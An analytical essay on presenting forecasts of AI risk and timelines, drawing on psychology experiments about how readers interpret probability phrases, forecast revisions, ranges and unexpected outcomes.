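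Yet the same chapter includes some probabilities. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the previous six, while superforecasters gave 8%. The report adds that forecasters raised this to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. It doesn't specify which group, but presumably it means the superforecasters, since 18% is lower than the experts' original figure. The report therefore doesn't reject forecasts in principle, but it uses them for the pace of progress and not for loss of control, where the stakes are higher and the answers would be harder to check.

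There is a reasonable case for leaving a number out. After the AI Impacts survey, one median of 5% became a headline that hid the wide spread of answers, and an official report would attract even more attention. But the report could still show the spread by stating what share of surveyed researchers put the risk below 1% and what share put it above 10%. That would give policymakers far more information than "expert opinion varies greatly", without committing the authors to any of those estimates.

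### What AI assessors could borrow

The IPCC's likelihood scale would be little help with extreme risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is "exceptionally unlikely" on the scale, and experts put it at 3%, which is "very unlikely". These terms would not show that the experts' estimate was eight times higher. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was 0.0001%, which would also be "exceptionally unlikely", although it is 3,800 times lower than their estimate for 2100.

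The confidence scale would be more useful. The International AI Safety Report already identifies where evidence is thin, but in ordinary prose, so readers have to judge whether "early evidence suggests" is weaker than "emerging research indicates". A fixed scale would let them compare claims within an edition. It would also make revisions easier to follow, because a new edition could move the claim that models recognise tests from low to high confidence without changing its assessment of how likely a disaster is.

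AI assessors could also copy the way climate researchers connect scenarios to consequences. Nobody gives a probability for the High emissions scenario, but researchers can use models to calculate a range of warming if it happens. The AI report includes both scenarios and risks, but it doesn't estimate how likely loss of control would be if progress accelerates or if it stalls. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked its panel to estimate the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

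The main weakness of the comparison with climate science is that the panel's answers are only judgments. Climate models rest on physics that scientists agree about and that will be the same in 2100. The closest equivalent in AI is scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power. They have held over a millionfold range of model sizes, but Bengio and colleagues stress that they are patterns in past results that could break down. They also predict technical scores, not usefulness or harm. No equation connects a model's score to the chance that it will resist human control, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

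Climate evidence also stays useful for much longer than evidence about AI. In 1979, a US scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, so the original estimate was still roughly right after 42 years.

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025. It stated that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous work. Later that February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The report put the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at 30 minutes, and expected that length to double every seven months if the trend continued. At that pace, it would have reached three hours in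 about the middle of 2027. METR measured slightly more than three hours in May 2026, about a year early, though it had also adopted a newer set of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

New evidence can also be reassuring. The laboratory trial in which AI did not clearly improve novices' work on viruses also appeared too late for the report. Bengio and colleagues could prepare for such results by stating in each edition which findings would change their assessment. Forecasters showed that experts can do this when they estimated the risk of an epidemic for several hypothetical trial results.

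## Experiments on how readers understand worst cases and revised forecasts

The IPCC tells its authors to use "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but readers interpret the phrase in their own ways. Psychologists have tested how people interpret such phrases, forecasts that change, and forecasts that seem to fail. Nearly all of this research concerns climate, snowstorms, volcanoes or official statistics. Its relevance to AI depends on how much each result relied on things AI forecasts lack, above all a record of past outcomes.

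### What readers think "very unlikely" means

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment on how people interpret the IPCC's terms for probability. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples, in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports, with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "likely", and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. In every sample, people gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

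The researchers randomly assigned people to see the sentences either as the IPCC printed them, along with its table of definitions, or with the numbers inside each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates matched the IPCC's meaning better, distinguished more clearly between the phrases, and varied less from one language to another.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its phrases to match ordinary usage. His team derived new ranges from what Americans said they meant by four of the phrases in daily life, then tested them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, but most still fell outside.

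The main finding should carry over to AI fairly well, because the meaning of a phrase doesn't depend on the forecaster's record. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave extinction from AI a 3% chance. If that were described as "very unlikely", a reader who took the phrase to mean 20% would overstate the risk almost sevenfold. Budescu considers the IPCC's range for "very unlikely" too narrow, but widening it would make the phrase less useful for extreme risks, because it would cover even more of the small probabilities that AI forecasters disagree about. The experiment also didn't test phrases for probabilities below 1%, or vaguer words such as "might" and "potential", which Lifland and Christiano used in their warnings of a takeover.

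### What readers expect after one revision

Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, describe a "trend effect" in which people who learn that a forecaster has raised or lowered a probability expect her to move it further in the same direction.

In the original experiments, participants read two forecasts by an invented expert, dated 2000 and 2013, and guessed what she would conclude ten years later. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the forecast rise or fall to the same value. The climate figures below come from 62 students in Oslo, and the grain figures from about half of a group of 101 students in Lillehammer.

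| Forecast for 2100 | First forecast | Second forecast | Average guess at the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75.4% |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62.2% |
| Sea level rise | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50.1 cm |
| Sea level rise | 60 cm | 40 cm | 36.9 cm |
| Chance of a given grain harvest | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Chance of a given grain harvest | 70% | 60% | 48% |

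A good forecaster's latest forecast already accounts for what she expects to learn, so the best guess at her third forecast is her second, whether that was higher or lower than her first. In five experiments, between 2% and 22% of participants gave that answer, depending on the condition.

People may expect the trend in forecasts to continue because they confuse a change in the forecast with a change in the world. If the sea itself had risen from 20 to 40 centimetres, it would be sensible to expect it to keep rising. This explanation is more likely than the alternative, that people were allowing for experts' reluctance to change their minds. The researchers tested that alternative by telling half of 243 American participants that a computer model had made the forecasts. About 68% of them still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who thought a scientist had made them.

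These forecasts concerned the distant future and came from strangers with no known record, so they resemble AI forecasts more closely than most other material psychologists have used. This evidence suggests that someone who read in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI later would have expected another delay, but in April he moved the date earlier by more than a year.

Expecting a forecast to keep moving in the same direction isn't always a mistake. Kokotajlo had himself announced that he expected his forecast to move towards earlier dates. Atanasov and colleagues found that participants in the IARPA tournaments would have been slightly more accurate if they had made each update 20–30% larger, so some extrapolation may be justified. But the Oslo students extrapolated much further. After a 10-point change in the probability of warming, they expected another 5 to 8 points in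 the same direction, or 54–78% of the first revision.

The experiments also gave participants almost no reason for the change, whereas AI forecasters usually publish one. Participants may have used the old forecast only because they assumed the researchers had mentioned it for a purpose. Explaining the change might reduce the effect, although Hohle and Teigen found that the effect persisted when people thought more carefully about the forecast.

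Comparing a risk with others seems to help readers notice how large it is. In another of the original experiments, 210 Americans read about earthquake risks in invented cities. In one city the risk had risen from 20% to 35%, in another it had stayed at 40%, and in a third it had fallen from 60% to 45%. People who saw all three expected to worry least in the city at 35%, which had the lowest risk. People who saw only one city reported about the same concern whichever city it was. Even when they saw the cities side by side, though, most people expected the rising risk to keep rising and the falling one to keep falling.

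### The cost of changing a forecast and the cost of being wrong

Weather forecasters sometimes delay an update because they fear that revising a forecast will reduce the public's trust. In October 2016, forecasters warned of historic winds in western Washington State and didn't immediately downgrade the warning when the danger receded. The winds were less extreme than forecast, and critics accused the forecasters of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether the fear of losing trust is justified.

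Burgeno and Joslyn asked University of Washington students to advise schools on whether to close for snow on Wednesday, using one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Students lost 2 points if they advised closing, and 6 if they advised staying open and at least six inches fell. They could convert their remaining points into cash. Each student made 24 decisions and learned how much snow fell each time. The researchers varied whether the two forecasts agreed and whether the second was right, and asked students to rate their trust on a six-point scale.

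| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students included in the analysis | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Trust lost through a revision, before students knew the outcome | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Trust lost through a revision, after they knew it | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Trust lost through an error | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Errors reduced trust more than revisions did in all three experiments. Errors had effects of 0.69 to 0.79 in Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, and revisions had effects of 0.24 to 0.61. Revisions reduced trust most in the third experiment, where every revision crossed the six-inch line and so changed the advice a student should give.

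The most useful comparison for a forecaster is between a revised forecast that proves right and an unchanged one that proves wrong. Students trusted the revised forecast more in the first two experiments, but the difference in the third was not statistically significant.

The students didn't extrapolate from the change between forecasts. In the first experiment, each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own snow estimates by 0.83 inches, and each extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.11. Someone who extrapolated would lower their estimate if Monday's forecast were higher, because a steeper drop to the same Tuesday forecast suggests less snow. People may extrapolate when they predict what a forecaster will say next, but not when they predict the event itself. The students had also had plenty of practice, which may be another reason they didn't extrapolate.

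In a later experiment, revising a forecast slightly increased trust instead of reducing it. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, gave 398 students 130 pairs of snowfall forecasts from historical records rather than invented ones. Each inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error increased them by about 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that revisions made students more cautious and aware of the uncertainty. Large revisions in these records also tended to occur when heavy snow was likely, so students may have learned that such revisions were a useful warning.

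Half of the students also saw the probability of six inches or more of snow. Seeing it lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%, reduced the effect of errors and led to better decisions. In the first experiment of 2020, adding probabilities had made no difference, but those probabilities did not predict heavy snow, which fell half the time regardless of the probability shown. Probabilities may therefore increase trust only when people can find out that the probabilities are reliable.

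Readers of a forecast about extinction or the arrival of AGI can't find out how accurate it was. Without errors to judge by, they might care more about revisions than the students did, or they might judge forecasters by their apparent motives. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish trust in the quality of a forecast from trust in a forecaster's intentions, and they measured only the first. The table's row for trust before the outcome is the best guide to AI forecasts, and it suggests that revisions reduce trust modestly. But those students had already seen other forecasts succeed or fail, and they had to wait one day for the outcome rather than decades.

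AI forecasters also disagree with each other. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, gave people snow forecasts from different sources at the same time. According to Burgeno and Joslyn's summary, disagreement between two sources didn't significantly reduce trust, and people gave both forecasts equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for two weather services, but it may not be for a superforecaster and an AI expert whose estimates differ eightfold. Averaging the superforecaster's 0.38% and the expert's 3% gives about 1.7%, which is more than four times the first estimate and more than half the second.

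### A range or a vague warning

Forecasters may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence warning that the figure was uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower".

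| Average rating out of 7 | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal warning reduced both. In the second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, the warning reduced trust in the number again, but not trust in its source.

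The verbal warning gave readers less information than the range, which may be why they trusted the number less. The range showed that the true figure was probably within 5% of the estimate. A reader told only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell that the error is so small, so it is sensible for her to be more doubtful.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers "when talking to the public is fine". That is fair for statistics, but AI Impacts publishes forecasts, whose ranges are far wider. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive more than 40 years after his median date. Readers might think such a range is honest, or that it shows he doesn't know. Van der Bles and colleagues tested ranges half and twice as wide as the original. They found no significant difference in how uncertain people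 thought the number was, but even the widest range extended only about 10% either side of the estimate.

Forecasters also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, cites research in which people trusted precise forecasts more than vague ones, although a precise forecast is less likely to include the actual outcome. Readers soon learn whether a narrow range for tomorrow was wrong, but a forecaster who gives one for 2100 can keep their extra trust for the rest of her career.

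### When an "unlikely" event happens

Jenkins and colleagues studied how an unexpected outcome affects a forecaster's credibility. They told 291 people about an erupting volcano and an expert's forecast that the lava would probably not travel 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the group, the expert called this distance "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. Participants rated the expert's trustworthiness and knowledge before and after learning that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 kilometres.

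The expert lost credibility in every group. The loss was greatest when the expert said only "unlikely" and smallest when the expert said only "20% likelihood", and people also considered the number less incorrect than the word. The expert lost significantly more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. In two further experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that numerical ranges protected credibility about as well as single numbers. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* reports related work that found no difference between formats before the outcome. A forecaster who tested her wording only on readers' first impressions would therefore miss the problem.

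In a conference poster, Jenkins (2018) offers the explanation that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% likelihood" draws attention to the possibility that it will. When the event happens, "unlikely" therefore seems to have drawn attention to the wrong outcome. In other research, people saw a chart of past outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never".

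This seems to contradict Budescu's finding that people read such phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, but the tasks differ. People may choose numbers nearer 50% when they have to interpret someone else's word, yet use "unlikely" themselves only for things they have never seen happen. In either case, "unlikely" without a number is a poor way to tell readers how probable something is.

Forecasters deserve to lose some credibility when an event they considered unlikely happens, and they should lose more if they gave it a lower probability. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters who had given it a 2.3% chance deserved to lose more credibility than the experts who had given it 8.6%. A good format for presenting forecasts should discourage readers from taking 2.3% to mean the event won't happen, without hiding that other forecasters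 came closer.

The volcano experiment applies well to nearer AI questions like that one, which resolve in public. It has less bearing on extinction, since no readers would survive to lose trust in the forecaster. A false alarm is the more relevant risk to the credibility of people who warn of an AI takeover. Burgeno and Joslyn describe an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which adding probabilities to weather warnings preserved trust better than issuing fewer false alarms did. Weather forecasters can show over many days that events they give a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. If someone gives a 25% chance of a takeover within a year and none happens, readers can judge her only by that one outcome, which she had considered more likely than a takeover.

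### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophes but remained just as concerned about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Critics of the debate over AI extinction often argue that it distracts people from these present harms, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested that claim on individual readers. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, the three online experiments showed different portrayals of AI risk to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain.

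This is the best evidence specific to AI, and it counts against the simplest version of the criticism. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can be very concerned about both extinction and discrimination, but a parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for discrimination. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain unsettled.

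Campaigners worry instead that warnings of extinction don't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health, citing a test of messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their claim is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning about extinction can make people more concerned about it and still mobilise them less than a warning about jobs.

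None of this shows how readers respond to a probability of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is more relevant because its Harvard audience gave probabilities. But the people who chose to attend were already very worried. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Their reactions are a poor guide to how someone new to the subject would respond.

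No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers to see different estimates of extinction risk or different AI timelines and then measured what they believed or whom they trusted. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline, nobody measured what their readers concluded.

### Presentation choices for AI forecasters

The experiments most strongly support putting a number in the same sentence as any likelihood phrase, and either putting the number first or using it alone. "A 3% chance" is better than "very unlikely", and probably better than "very unlikely (3%)". A forecaster who is unsure of her number should give a range instead of a general warning about uncertainty.

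The snow experiments also support publishing a revision as soon as the evidence justifies it. Delaying might preserve a little trust at first, but it will usually lose more if the old forecast fails. The case for prompt revision is weaker for questions about 2100, because today's readers may never see the error. But the same forecaster usually also makes nearer-term predictions that readers can check. The AI Futures Project, for example, graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025.

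Several important choices in how to present AI forecasts haven't been tested directly. Nobody seems to know whether readers distinguish a modal year from a median, whether they remember the condition attached to a conditional forecast, or whether a detailed story such as *AI 2027* makes its ending seem more likely even when the authors give a probability beside it. Writing a probability of 0.4% as "1 in 250" might also change how seriously readers take it. Karger and colleagues found that a similar change of format, combined with examples of rare events, greatly lowered the estimates people gave, but they didn't test how people read someone else's estimates.

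The hardest untested choice is how to show an old forecast. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for January's confusion because it hadn't displayed its earlier medians prominently. Displaying them would let readers compare one median with another, but readers could also extrapolate a trend from the two. An experiment could test which effect is stronger by showing one group of readers only the new date, a second group both dates, and a third group both dates with the reason for the change. If the forecasters changed the date because they fixed a bug in their model, readers who understand that should have no reason to expect the next revision to move in the same direction.
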